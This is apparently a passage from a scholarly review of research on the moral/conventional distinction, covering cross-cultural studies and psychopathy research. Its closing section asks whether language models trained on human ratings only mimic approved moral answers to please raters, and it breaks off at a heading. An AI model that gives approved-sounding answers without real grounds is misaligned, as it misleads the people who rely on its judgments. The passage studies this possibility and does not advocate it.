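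Stich and colleagues also objected to the hypothesis itself. Many rights are local. At the time, a fifteen-year-old could hold a driving licence in New Zealand but had to wait until eighteen in India, and the New Zealand parliament could have raised the age at any time. Nobody would expect people to judge that violating this sort of right is wrong in every country, so Sousa and colleagues must mean rights that people take to be universal and inalienable. But people who believe that an act violates a right that holds at all times and places, and that no authority can remove, need only be consistent to give the moral pattern. The hypothesis then predicts little except that people don't contradict themselves, and it would be just as true of harmless acts that violated such a right.

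This is a serious objection to the hypothesis as a theory about harm. It is a weaker objection to using the interview to find out what a judgment is based on, because that use requires people's answers to follow from their grounds, and Sousa's result suggests that they mostly do. The result also means that an interviewer can't infer the grounds from the act. Two people can watch the same simulated interrogation and agree about the injuries but disagree about whether anyone's rights are at stake.

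Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, notes that the contrast between playground and grown-up misdeeds can't explain the results, because two of the nine pairs were playground cases and came out much like the rest. These two are evidently the hitting and the hair-pulling, and more than half of the participants accepted the hitting when nothing prohibited it. Rosas also argues that in some of the stories participants face an authority's rule as well as a moral one, and some of them let the authority's rule override the moral one. That makes these stories different from the typical moral cases in Turiel's interviews.

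The second fault is in the stories about the whippings, the spanking and the prisoner. Rosas points out that the victims in these stories are wrongdoers being punished, whereas the victims in the usual stories have done nothing to deserve harm. Rules about corporal punishment plausibly depend on authority in a way that rules about harming the innocent don't. Similarly, a judge may send a burglar to prison, but the burglar's neighbours may not lock him up for the same number of years. Someone who says so understands that imprisonment hurts, but thinks that only certain people are entitled to impose it.

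Punishment can't explain every case, because the commandos had done nothing wrong and theirs is the largest difference in the table. In their case, the expected benefit is the justification. In *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm*, Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook (2013) asked participants to judge the physical abuse of a person under interrogation, which was expected to yield information that would prevent terrorist attacks. Whether the military authority had prohibited or prescribed the abuse significantly influenced their judgments. Two of Kelly's main critics therefore agree that people treat some serious harms as depending on authority. They disagree with Kelly's team about how far this extends, particularly whether it includes harms that look like plain injustice.

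A simpler worry is that participants answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. In the story about Mr. Williams, they read that whipping was legal and that almost everyone approved of it, and then answered whether it is OK for him to whip the sailor. They might well have taken this as a question about what people accepted at the time. If so, a "yes" would not show what they themselves thought of flogging.

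Quintelier, Fessler and De Smet (2012), in *The case of the drunken sailor*, returned to that example, criticized the existing measures of generalizability, and reported findings that in their view call for changing them. Also in 2012, the philosopher Ben Fraser objected that the 2007 experiment was confounded, meaning that its versions differed in more than the feature under study. *Confounds in moral/conventional studies* (2015) replies that the results held up once Quintelier's team removed the confounds, and that attempts to prove the distinction exists are also systematically confounded.

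### Theft, rape and wife-beating in seven societies

A better test would use acts that nobody could mistake for discipline or training. The anthropologist Daniel Fessler, who had worked on the 2007 study, took this approach with a larger group in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015). They wrote seven short stories, and in each a man wrongs somebody. He steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, cheats a stranger in a market, rapes a woman he doesn't know, injures a friend who had hurt him by accident, or spreads a false rumour that his rival is a thief. In the last story he starts a fight and bribes a witness, so that the innocent man is punished.

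Fessler and colleagues argued that condemning someone is risky, because he or his friends may retaliate, so the habit must bring benefits that outweigh the risk. It can deter people from wronging the person who condemns, and it can show that she is a reliable partner. These benefits come from people who know her, so an ancestor who raged at misdeeds far away would have gained little. One who ignored the opinion of local leaders might have condemned things that her neighbours accepted. The researchers therefore predicted "moral parochialism", the idea that people condemn an act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if an authority approves of it. A rival theory in social psychology predicts that people condemn distant acts more severely, on the grounds that they think about remote events more abstractly and therefore in more moral terms.

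The researchers interviewed 237 adults from seven societies. The Tsimane' and the Shuar are indigenous South American peoples who live by gardening, hunting and fishing, and the Yasawans are Fijian villagers who fish and garden. The Karo Batak grow rice in rural Indonesia, and the Sursurunga are gardeners in Melanesia. The other two groups came from Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine, and from two cities in California. Interviewers read the stories aloud in the local language and checked that people had understood them. Participants then rated what the man had done on a five-point scale, from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", by pointing to a printed line. They rated it three more times, supposing first that a suitable local authority had called it "not bad", then that it had happened in the distant past, and finally that it had happened far away in another society.

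People rated the original acts as bad or extremely bad 95% of the time. Using only those cases, Fessler and colleagues found that people in all seven societies condemned an act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, independently of age, sex and education. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the trends in the other three were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments most. Yasawans softened theirs much less, and only for time and distance, while the Californians fell in the middle. Judgments about cheating a stranger in the market were among the least affected by context for the Shuar and the Ukrainians, but among the most affected for the Yasawans, the Tsimane' and the Californians.

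### Milder, or no longer wrong?

Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa thought the new stories were an excellent test of their own hypothesis, since the victims in them suffer obvious injustice, but they drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (2016), they counted how many judgments of wrongdoing remained after each change of context. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of judgments that remained "bad" or "extremely bad", and the figure in brackets is the share that didn't become even one step milder.

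| Society | People interviewed | An authority says it is "not bad" | It happened long ago | It happened far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 30 | 88% (69%) | 77% (59%) | 84% (67%) |
| Shuar | 32 | 94% (80%) | 92% (78%) | 92% (75%) |
| Yasawa | 49 | 87% (75%) | 86% (75%) | 83% (73%) |
| Karo Batak | 34 | 96% (70%) | 91% (67%) | 91% (63%) |
| Sursurunga | 30 | 96% (83%) | 97% (81%) | 98% (82%) |
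| Storozhnitsa | 30 | 98% (69%) | 89% (56%) | 88% (57%) |
| California | 32 | 86% (81%) | 90% (81%) | 89% (80%) |

Turiel's interview tests whether people think an act would still be wrong, and everywhere the great majority of judgments were that it would. Even at the lowest figure in the table, more than three quarters of the Tsimane' judgments stayed the same when the act was set in the distant past. Piazza and Sousa add that some of those who deferred to the authority may have assumed he knew something more, such as why the man had hit his wife. The data can't confirm this, because participants weren't asked how unjust they thought the act was before and after they heard the authority's opinion.

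Piazza and Sousa went further and doubted that a change from "extremely bad" to "bad" means much. They argued that people probably use the scale to say whether something is wrong. Among the judgments that stayed on the "wrong" side of the scale, 16% became milder and 10% became harsher.

In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied that they had predicted only that a remote rape would trouble people less, not that people would stop judging it wrong. If context made no difference, they argued, as many people should become harsher as become milder. In their own count, averaged across the societies, people who became milder outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one for the distant past, and eleven to one for distant places. They also recoded the answers into the two categories that Piazza and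 Sousa preferred, and still found evidence for parochialism in six of the seven societies.

The argument from ratios has a weakness that neither side mentions. A participant who starts at "extremely bad" can't become harsher, so any change in her answer, even out of boredom or inattention, must be towards leniency. Fessler and colleagues also analysed only judgments that started at one of the two lowest points on the scale, so more judgments would soften than harden even if context had no effect. The ratios therefore exaggerate the effect of context, but this bias is unlikely to explain all of the softening, because boredom wouldn't obviously soften judgments about distant places so much more than judgments about acts approved by authorities.

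The table also shows that people can judge an act less severely without ceasing to condemn it. In Storozhnitsa, 31% of judgments became milder when an authority approved, but only 2% changed from wrong to not wrong. In Yasawa, fewer became milder (25%), but 13% changed to not wrong. Fessler's analysis finds a strong effect of authority in Storozhnitsa and none in Yasawa, though Yasawans were more likely to say that the authority had made the act acceptable. For deciding whether people grasp that beating one's wife is wrong, whether they stop condemning it matters more than whether they condemn it less severely.

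Participants in this study might also have been reporting what other people thought. Fessler and colleagues gave two reasons against this. People commonly believe that morals were better in the past, so someone reporting her ancestors' views should have judged the acts more harshly. The effect of distance also varied from story to story, whereas participants should have imagined their ancestors as having one uniform outlook. Neither reason is very convincing. A woman may admire her grandparents' honesty and also know that people in their day accepted a man hitting his wife. She would then report different attitudes for different stories.

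Fessler and colleagues compared their method to testing for an inborn fear of snakes with rubber ones. If a quarter of people around the world were frightened by a rubber snake but not by a frayed electric cord, that would be evidence about everybody's psychology, because a rubber snake is such a weak stimulus. The comparison is a reasonable defence of their evolutionary theory, which requires only a general tendency, but it doesn't support using the study against Turiel's test. People can care less about remote wrongs and still judge them wrong, just as they can grieve less for strangers than for friends without thinking that strangers' deaths don't matter.

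### A kind with exceptions

How many departures from the pattern Turiel's account can withstand depends on what kind of thing a moral judgment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of the moral pattern that Kelly's team itself sketched and Kumar and Stich later worked out. It draws on Hilary Putnam's 1975 argument that scientists, not the users of a word, find out what belongs to a natural kind such as gold or water. Scientists start with samples that everyone would call gold and look for properties that most of the samples share and most other things lack. If they find a group of such properties, and a law explains why they occur together, they conclude that having these properties makes something gold.

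On this view, Turiel did the same with judgments. His clear samples were judgments about acts such as unprovoked hitting, and these judgments shared two properties, authority independence and generalizability. Philosophers' failure to agree on a definition of morality then doesn't matter, just as disputes about the word "gold" don't matter to a chemist. Exceptions are also less threatening than they would be to a definition, because the cluster, as Kumar says, "is not supposed to be exceptionless", just as most tigers have four legs but one that has lost a leg is still a tiger.

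Exceptions of that sort have causes unrelated to what tigers are. Sergeant Anderson's case isn't obviously like this, because about half of the participants who read it changed their answer, and a similar share might well do so if the study were repeated. Kumar could reply that judgments about authorized training aren't clear examples of moral judgment. That is fair at the start of an inquiry, when researchers need uncontroversial cases. But if they keep excluding every case in which permission matters, their finding that permission never matters to moral judgments will be a result of how they chose the sample.

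The defence also requires that the properties occur together in the same judgment. The 2007 study couldn't test that, because each participant saw only one pair of stories. Somebody who excused Mr. Williams because of his century was never asked whether a captain's permission would excuse Mr. Adams. In the seven societies, every participant considered all three changes. Piazza and Sousa counted the changes separately, but their figures still give a minimum for the share of judgments that stayed the same under all three. Among the Sursurunga, 4% of judgments changed with authority, 3% with time and 2% with distance. These add up to 9%, so at least 91% of judgments stayed the same throughout. The same calculation gives at least 65% in California and 49% among the Tsimane'.

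So in every society, about half or more of the judgments about plainly unjust acts had all the features at once. This is the best evidence for a cluster in these studies, but it isn't enough for the defence, because Fessler's team included no conventional misdeeds. To be a natural kind, the cluster must also distinguish moral misdeeds from conventional ones. It would not do so if the Tsimane' also said that breaches of etiquette were wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities thought.

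### Does the cluster extend to motives?

If moral judgments form a natural kind, they should share properties beyond those that led researchers to group them, just as gold conducts electricity as well as being yellow and heavy. One candidate is internalization, the extent to which people follow a norm because they want to and not because others expect it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her distinction between social and moral norms on something similar. In her theory, people follow a social norm only if they believe that others follow it and expect them to do so, but they follow a moral norm regardless.

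*Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* reports an attempt to measure this with 535 Americans. Each participant considered eight behaviours of one type (conventional, harm, fairness, generosity or purity), four that people should do and four that they should avoid. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how important each behaviour was, whether they would do it because they wanted to or because others expected it, and how much having an audience or seeing others do it would affect them.

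People rated harmful behaviours as about 11 points more important to avoid than breaches of convention. Among behaviours that people should do, harm-related and conventional items did not reliably differ in importance, but people rated wanting to as a stronger reason for doing the harm-related ones, by about 9.5 points. Among behaviours to avoid, the two kinds did not differ in this motivation or in how much reputation mattered. Most of the comparisons therefore depend on whether the behaviour is one to do or one to avoid. For this reason, the researchers call the difference between moral and social norms one of degree, although they rank harm norms as the most internalized.

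The result for fairness is a bigger problem for Turiel than the blurred boundary, because injustice is as central to his definition of morality as harm. People rated their own wishes as 8.5 points less of a motive for acting fairly than for following conventions, and the gap between fairness and harm was 18 points. They also rated fairness as very important. The researchers suggest that fairness may belong with the social norms, where people do their part provided that others do theirs. But a sense of fairness often depends on what others do without being any less moral. For example, a person who stops paying into a shared fund when everybody else has stopped isn't treating honesty as a matter of etiquette.

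Two features of the study limit what it shows about a natural kind. Its main analyses controlled for how moral each behaviour seemed to people, which could remove part of the difference at issue, although the results were largely the same without that adjustment. It also included no questions about permission, other places or other times, so it can't show whether the norms people have made their own are also the norms they think no authority can lift.

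### A distinction among social norms

Perhaps the line was never meant to separate morality from social rules. The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in 2017 that moral rules are a kind of social norm. If he is right, it is unsurprising that measures of internalization show a gradient, with rules against hurting people near one end and table manners near the other, and that people who learned their morality from a community attend to what its leaders accept. According to the internalization study, social domain theorists also regard moral rules and conventions as two types of social norm, and insist only that people reason about them differently.

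Heath's view makes authority independence harder to interpret. A community can maintain a norm that none of its officials can suspend, much as a teacher can't change the grammar of English. A child who says that the teacher couldn't make hitting OK may only have noticed that teachers can't change this rule. To rule this out, the interviewer would have to ask about a society without the rule, as some versions of the interview do. Even then, an answer of "still wrong" could reflect the parochialism that Southwood described.

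Turiel's group replied to the case of the widow who eats fish by saying that people disagree about which acts hurt somebody. A defender of the distinction can also use this reply to explain disagreements within a culture as well as between cultures, and someone who gave up the distinction would lose a way of describing them. The reply works less well for the drunken sailor, because five lashes presumably hurt as much in 1700 as in 2004, and people who excuse Mr. Williams can accept that.

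Another part of the defence applies better to the sailor, namely that people judge those who perform acts as well as the acts themselves. A man who whips a sailor when every officer does so, and when nobody has ever told him that it is wrong, is less to blame than one who does it on a modern ship against everything he has been taught. A participant who thinks so may still hold that the whipping itself was wrong. Kelly and colleagues asked whether it was OK "for Mr. Williams" to whip the sailor, and then how participants would rate his behaviour, which encourages people to take his circumstances into account. Fessler and colleagues asked how each act would affect the man's reputation, but only in the original, local version of the story. An interviewer could ask both whether the officer of 300 years ago was a bad man and whether the sailor was wronged. If most of those who excuse the officer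 answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, they were judging his guilt, and their view of flogging fits the moral pattern.

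## Prisoners who may fail the test: from a wrong pattern to a missing concept

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the moral/conventional task to people whose grasp of morality was already in doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he interviewed twenty prisoners charged with murder or manslaughter, ten of them psychopaths. Psychopaths typically reason normally and can state moral and social rules, but they often break them and show no guilt. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy with a checklist by Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare).

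Blair used school stories even with these prisoners. Dolan and Fullam (2010) reused his eight stories and list them in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. In the moral ones, a child hits another, knocks another over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. Dolan and Fullam asked Turiel's questions about permission and reasons, and added a rating of how bad each act was, from 1 to 10. They didn't ask about other schools or countries, and accounts of Blair's results also cover only permission, seriousness and reasons.

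The ten prisoners who weren't psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths treated the two kinds of story alike and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare.

Someone who, like Ana, knows only which acts are forbidden should say that the teacher's permission makes all of them OK, including the hitting. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy 2013) reports that Blair's psychopaths, who were in prison over killings, instead tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. They maintained, for example, that talking in class is wrong even when the teacher has allowed it.

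### Looking reformed

Blair thought psychopaths failed to make the distinction because they lack empathy. In his original theory, which Levy describes in a review of Blair's book *The Psychopath*, a "violence inhibition mechanism" makes other people's distress unpleasant, and moral learning builds on that reaction. A child with a working mechanism comes to dislike hitting because the victim's crying is unpleasant, whatever the teacher has said. A child without one learns "don't hit" and "don't talk in class" only as school rules.

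Sackris notes in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that researchers were already abandoning this mechanism by the mid-2000s, but the belief that psychopaths can't properly understand morality persisted. Emotion is still central in Blair's *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality* (2017), which argues that moral development depends partly on learning which things go with reward or punishment and partly on learning the results of one's own actions.

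A lack of empathy could explain why the psychopaths treated both kinds of story alike, but not why they condemned everything. Blair suggested that the prisoners insisted every rule always holds in order to appear reformed, which might get them released earlier.

The other ten prisoners presumably wanted to be released too, and they didn't condemn everything, so being in prison can't by itself explain the answers. Blair has to combine the two parts of his account, the wish for release and the missing distinction. A prisoner who sees why talking in class is up to the teacher can say so without seeming dangerous, but one who doesn't see it has to guess which answer will sound respectable, and "always wrong" is the safe guess. This explanation is coherent, but it is a lot to infer from ten people, especially since they said the opposite of what the missing distinction alone would predict.

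Taken at face value, the answers might show that psychopaths regard all norms as moral, as Levy notes. A third possibility is that the prisoners had trouble imagining that the rule didn't exist. Royzman and colleagues suggested this about less reflective people who condemned wearing pajamas at work regardless of what society thought. Normal intelligence doesn't rule out such difficulty. All three explanations fit the answers, but only Blair's assumes that the prisoners were putting on a performance.

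### Teenagers who were too lenient

In 1997 Blair compared children with psychopathic tendencies with children who had other emotional and behavioural problems, and in 2001 he and two colleagues tested a larger sample. According to Dolan and Fullam's summary of both studies, the children with psychopathic traits did not differ from the others in whether they called the acts OK or how bad they thought them. They distinguished less between moral and conventional acts only once the teacher had allowed the acts. The 1997 study found no difference in how often the children mentioned the victim, but in the 2001 study those with psychopathic traits did so less often once the rules had changed.

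Dolan and Fullam's participants were 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England, all with a diagnosis of conduct disorder. Their offences ranged from drug crimes to homicide, and their average IQ was 86. The researchers divided the boys into three groups by psychopathy score, which the interviewer didn't know. On the ordinary questions, the 45 boys with the highest scores distinguished moral from conventional violations as well as the others did.

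The highest scorers were more lenient than the lowest, tending to see both kinds of act as more permissible and the conventional ones as less serious. When the teacher gave permission, they distinguished less between the two kinds than the 31 boys in the middle group did. The researchers report no such difference between the highest and the 39 lowest scorers, which is odd if the ability to draw the distinction declines steadily as psychopathy increases.

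So psychopathic adults who failed to distinguish the two kinds of act erred towards strictness, while teenagers with psychopathic traits leaned towards leniency. That fits the idea that adults put on strictness for the interviewer. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, a research summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits showed a broader range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults do. It suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may "simply get better at presenting themselves in socially desirable ways".

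### Choosing exactly half

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed the study in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) so that participants would gain nothing by condemning everything. They tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. According to Levy, participants received a list of misdeeds, were told that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and had to sort them accordingly.

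Suppose Blair's eight stories were presented this way. A prisoner would have to name four acts as wrong whatever the teacher said, so he could not try to look strict by naming all eight. Each time he named a conventional act he would leave out a moral one, so his mistakes would come in pairs and his score out of eight could only be 8, 6, 4, 2 or 0. There are 70 ways to choose four acts from eight, so a prisoner choosing at random would have a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score and would get four right on average.

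In the experiment, offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that "insufficient data exist to infer that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong". A sample more than five times the size of Blair's supports this modest claim.

According to Levy, intelligence explained 54% of the variance in how accurately offenders sorted the acts. Offenders who scored higher on the affective part of the psychopathy checklist, which covers traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, sorted them less accurately. If that finding is reliable, Blair may have been partly right about emotion, even though total psychopathy scores made no difference.

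Levy objects that the new format changed the task. Blair had asked prisoners whether they themselves thought an act was wrong independently of the rules. Levy argues that once participants know that half the acts belong in one category, they are predicting how most people would classify the acts. An anthropologist could make the same predictions about a society whose morality she rejects. He also thinks that telling psychopaths how many acts to pick gave them help that Blair's prisoners did not have.

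Both points have some merit, and the figure for intelligence supports them. Turiel designed his interview so that a four-year-old could pass it. If adults' scores on a modified version depend heavily on intelligence, that version probably also measures their skill at working out what the experimenter has in mind.

The forced choice also requires only a ranking. Somebody who thinks all eight acts are wrong whatever the teacher says can pick the worst four, and somebody who thinks none of them are can pick the four that people usually object to most. If the moral acts are also the more serious ones, both will get a perfect score without considering whether the teacher's permission matters. The philosopher David Shoemaker had made a related criticism in 2011 of Blair's version of the task, in which judgments of seriousness were central. Shoemaker doubted that people always see moral misdeeds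 as more serious than conventional ones, and cited Fitton and Dowker's finding that children stopped separating the two kinds when they were equally serious. A forced choice between equally serious acts would be a much better test of whether psychopaths can distinguish moral from conventional misdeeds.

### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Philosophers took up Blair's study because of an old disagreement about motivation. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby motivated, to some extent, not to do it. Externalists think that motivation requires a separate desire, such as a wish to do the right thing. The test case is the "amoralist", who calls acts right and wrong as other people do but doesn't care whether they are. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist isn't making moral judgments. R.M. Hare suggested in 1963 that people can use moral words in an "inverted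 commas" sense, reporting what others call wrong without calling it wrong themselves, as an atheist might say that a cathedral is "holy".

Psychopaths look like real amoralists and so, to borrow the philosopher Adina Roskies's phrase, like "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Blair's results gave internalists a possible reply. If psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from breaches of school rules, perhaps they don't have the concept of moral wrongness. Jesse Prinz accordingly denied that they have "normal moral concepts", and Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine wrote that psychopaths "do not mean what the rest of us mean when using moral terms".

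Sackris counted 1,830 citations of Blair's 1995 article, and 769 of the citing works published since 2010 contained the word "philosophy". Philosophers have defended internalism and sentimentalism, and argued both for and against moral rationalism, using the idea that psychopaths can't make moral judgments.

Blair's results fit Hare's idea poorly. A person who uses "wrong" to report what others think, and knows what they think, will pass the test by answering the permission question as they would. He'll say that if the teacher allowed both, hitting would still be wrong but talking in class would be fine. Blair's psychopaths gave answers that most people around them would reject, so if they were reporting other people's opinions, their reports were inaccurate.

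The inverted-commas reading fits Aharoni's results much better, and Levy applies it to them. He accepts that psychopaths can sort misdeeds much as other people do, but argues that they may only be tracking how others use moral words. Knowing that hitting is wrong requires believing that it is, and someone who only tracks usage may not believe it. Unlike the internalist, Levy doesn't infer missing judgments from missing motivation. He predicts that psychopaths who were asked the right questions and had no reason to impress anyone would deny that some moral requirements bind them.

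Researchers could test that prediction, but until they do, both failing and passing count as evidence that psychopaths lack moral understanding. Levy takes their failure to make the distinction in Blair's study to show that they lack the concept, and explains their success in Aharoni's as copying. He has independent reasons for each step, chiefly the change in the task and the evidence about empathy. Still, the interview can no longer settle whether psychopaths have the concept, since they could pass it either way.

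*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of work on moral dilemmas, describes a study that comes closer to a direct test. American online workers with different levels of psychopathy said either whether they personally found an action acceptable or whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's understanding of what society condemns, its relation to their answers should have been the same in both conditions. If it affected only personal standards, as the inverted-commas reading suggests, it should have mattered only when people gave their own opinion. The results suggest that both play a role. The participants were not imprisoned psychopaths, and the dilemmas don't ask about a teacher's permission, but the design separates personal standards from understanding of what society condemns, which Blair's and Aharoni's studies did not.

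### How much of the concept is missing?

Victor Kumar thinks that philosophers have read too much into Blair's findings. In his view, the findings show that psychopaths "do not have a full grasp of moral concepts", but not that they have no grasp of them. He calls their judgments "proto moral judgments". Roskies also denied that the studies establish that psychopaths lack moral concepts or can use moral words only in inverted commas.

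On Kumar's proposal, someone can have a partial grasp of "wrong", just as someone who doesn't know that whales are mammals can still have the concept of a whale. This fits his view that moral judgment is a natural kind whose features usually, but not always, occur together. The claim that psychopaths partly grasp the concept is also much easier to defend than the claim that they lack it completely, because anyone who answers that hitting is wrong and should be punished is surely getting something right. But if psychopaths understand that moral wrongs are serious, forbidden and punished, without understanding that the victim's pain is what makes hitting wrong, they lack the part of the concept that the interview was supposed to detect.

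Other research gives some hints about which part might be missing. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave 222 adult male offenders a questionnaire about five moral concerns. Offenders with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but their support for authority, loyalty and purity did not differ in this way. Turiel counts harm and fairness as moral concerns, so the gap seems to be where Blair would expect it. But the result fits poorly with Blair's idea that psychopathic prisoners try to appear reformed, since a prisoner trying to make a good impression would surely have professed great concern for preventing harm. Perhaps a questionnaire for a research project gave prisoners less reason to try.

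Another test uses accidents, in which the person who caused the harm didn't intend it or break a rule on purpose, so the victim's injury is almost the only thing to object to. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths judged accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did, as one would expect of people who give the victim's injury little weight. But excusing accidents is often a sign of maturity, since preschoolers who can't yet read intentions judge accidents too harshly. A lenient answer could therefore come from understanding excuses or from not being troubled by the victim's injury.

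Asking about harm may also miss the problem if psychopaths have learned the abstract rule that injuring people is wrong. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes studies of community volunteers that separated judgments about injuring people from judgments about frightening them, and found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear. The researchers argue that ordinary dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim's distress. Similarly, a prisoner who has heard "he got hurt" many times in court may say it easily.

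This evidence does not show a large, clear deficit. In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used the moral/conventional task and five very different tools. They tentatively concluded that any abnormalities in psychopaths' moral judgments are much subtler than their behaviour suggests. They wrote that psychopaths "might not have any specific deficits in moral cognition", though their emotions, empathy and actions differ. The reviewers' caution seems right, but it applies more to verdicts than to the grounds for them, and Ana and Ben differed only in their grounds.

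### Double-parking and blame

Levy and others also used Blair's results to argue that psychopaths aren't fully responsible for what they do. In a 2007 paper, Levy reasoned that psychopaths think hurting someone is wrong only because it is against the rules, which makes it no worse to them than double-parking. Because double-parking deserves much less blame than knowingly committing a serious moral wrong, Levy concluded that psychopaths deserve much less blame for their violent acts, and perhaps none. Fine and Kennett argued that offenders who don't understand the moral–conventional distinction aren't moral agents. All three consider moral responsibility necessary for criminal responsibility, so they conclude that the criminal law shouldn't hold psychopaths responsible either.

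Levy's comparison with double-parking goes beyond what the interviews showed. Blair's psychopaths said that even minor breaches of school rules would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them, and they did not dismiss hitting as if it were a parking offence. If they meant what they said, they took all rules very seriously, which gives little reason to excuse them for killing someone. The argument for excusing them depends on Blair's further claim that they were only pretending to be strict, which the study didn't test.

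Heidi Maibom, Manuel Vargas and Nichols accept that psychopaths may not distinguish moral from conventional rules, but deny that this excuses them. Psychopaths know that norms forbid many things and that breaking them brings sanctions, which Maibom considers enough for both moral and criminal responsibility. Vargas and Nichols point out that people blame and punish those who break merely conventional rules, and ask why psychopaths can't be held responsible on the same basis.

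Levy describes a reply to Vargas and Nichols, based on the claim that many conventions matter because other people rely on them. Someone who jumps a queue breaks a rule and also frustrates people who reasonably expected everyone to follow it. If psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, they can't appreciate this either, so they deserve at most the blame that attaches to breaking the most trivial conventions, such as rules of fashion. This reply succeeds only if punishment depends on how well the offender understands why the rule matters. The law usually requires less. For example, a court can fine a driver who thinks the parking rules are pointless.

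Levy has a second argument for blaming psychopaths less, which doesn't depend on the moral/conventional task. He holds that how much blame an action deserves depends partly on what the agent intended and which facts the agent took to be relevant. Somebody who learned the rule against hurting people without appreciating what distress is like doesn't intend the same wrong as somebody who does. Levy adds that harming a *person*, as opposed to an animal that isn't a person, requires some understanding of what makes persons valuable. He thinks psychopaths lack this understanding because they are bad at "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future.

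Shoemaker draws the most cautious conclusion, that Blair's studies don't establish anything firm about psychopaths' responsibility. Besides the problem of seriousness, he cites Haidt's and Kelly's findings. If ordinary people sometimes think that the wrongness of a harmful act depends on authority, or that a harmless act is wrong whatever the authorities say, then failing to draw Turiel's line in the usual place can't by itself remove a person's responsibility. For example, we would still hold a student from Porto Alegre responsible for her actions if she thought eating a pet dog was universally wrong.

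### When the respondent wants to please

A psychopath in prison has an especially strong reason to give the answer an interviewer wants to hear. Job applicants and children talking to a visiting adult also have a reason to do so, and language models may behave similarly because developers train them to give answers that people approve of. The table shows how four kinds of respondent would answer if the teacher permitted all eight of Blair's acts. The last column subtracts the second figure from the first, which gives a simple measure of how well someone separates moral from conventional transgressions.

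| Respondent | Moral acts still wrong | Conventional acts still wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by what happens to the victim | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| Judges by the rule in force | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Condemns everything to look good | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Knows what most people say and repeats it | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 |

An interviewer who asked only about the moral acts would give full marks to the third respondent, who hasn't distinguished moral acts from conventional ones. The difference score corrects for that, but it gives both the second and third respondents zero, though they failed for opposite reasons. Researchers need to publish the scores for moral and conventional acts separately, because the direction of an error is often the best clue to its cause.

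The first and last respondents get identical scores in every column, as Ben and Cleo would. Among people who know the expected answers, respondents of the last kind become more common as the incentive to please gets stronger. Promising confidentiality may reduce that incentive but doesn't guarantee that it has gone. Asking about the agreed push into the pile of leaves is a better check, if the respondent hasn't heard the example before.

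There is a simpler check for the third respondent. Haidt's team used it in Brazil when they asked children whether it was perfectly OK for a girl to go for a walk dressed in blue. Blair's eight stories all describe misdeeds, so we can't tell from them whether a prisoner would have condemned the girl too.

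## Language models' answers to moral and conventional cases

A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, most of which treats cruelty and theft as wrong. Its developers then train it on ratings, from people or from another model, to give more of the answers the raters preferred. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that raters reward language about human rights and avoiding harm whether or not the model has "internalized those principles".

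The finished model has therefore learned from many approved judgments. It may have learned that the condemned acts all hurt or wrong somebody, and so judge as Ben does. Or it may have learned only which acts its trainers condemned, as Ana learned the school rules and Cleo her two lists. The examples seldom separate these possibilities, since most rules about how to treat people forbid things that hurt them. The same overlap appears in the main set of scenarios in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, where the option that followed the norm was almost always the less harmful one too.

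No published study seems to have asked a language model Turiel's permission question or the question about other places and times. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts. The most common framework was moral foundations theory, Haidt's later account of morality as several distinct concerns. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) lists questionnaires based on that theory and a test based on Kohlberg's stages among the prominent instruments, but not Turiel's interview.

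The nearest evidence comes from studies that used similar material and asked something else. (To say that a model condemns an act means here only that its answer classes the act as wrong.)

### GPT-4 and the T-shirt at the funeral

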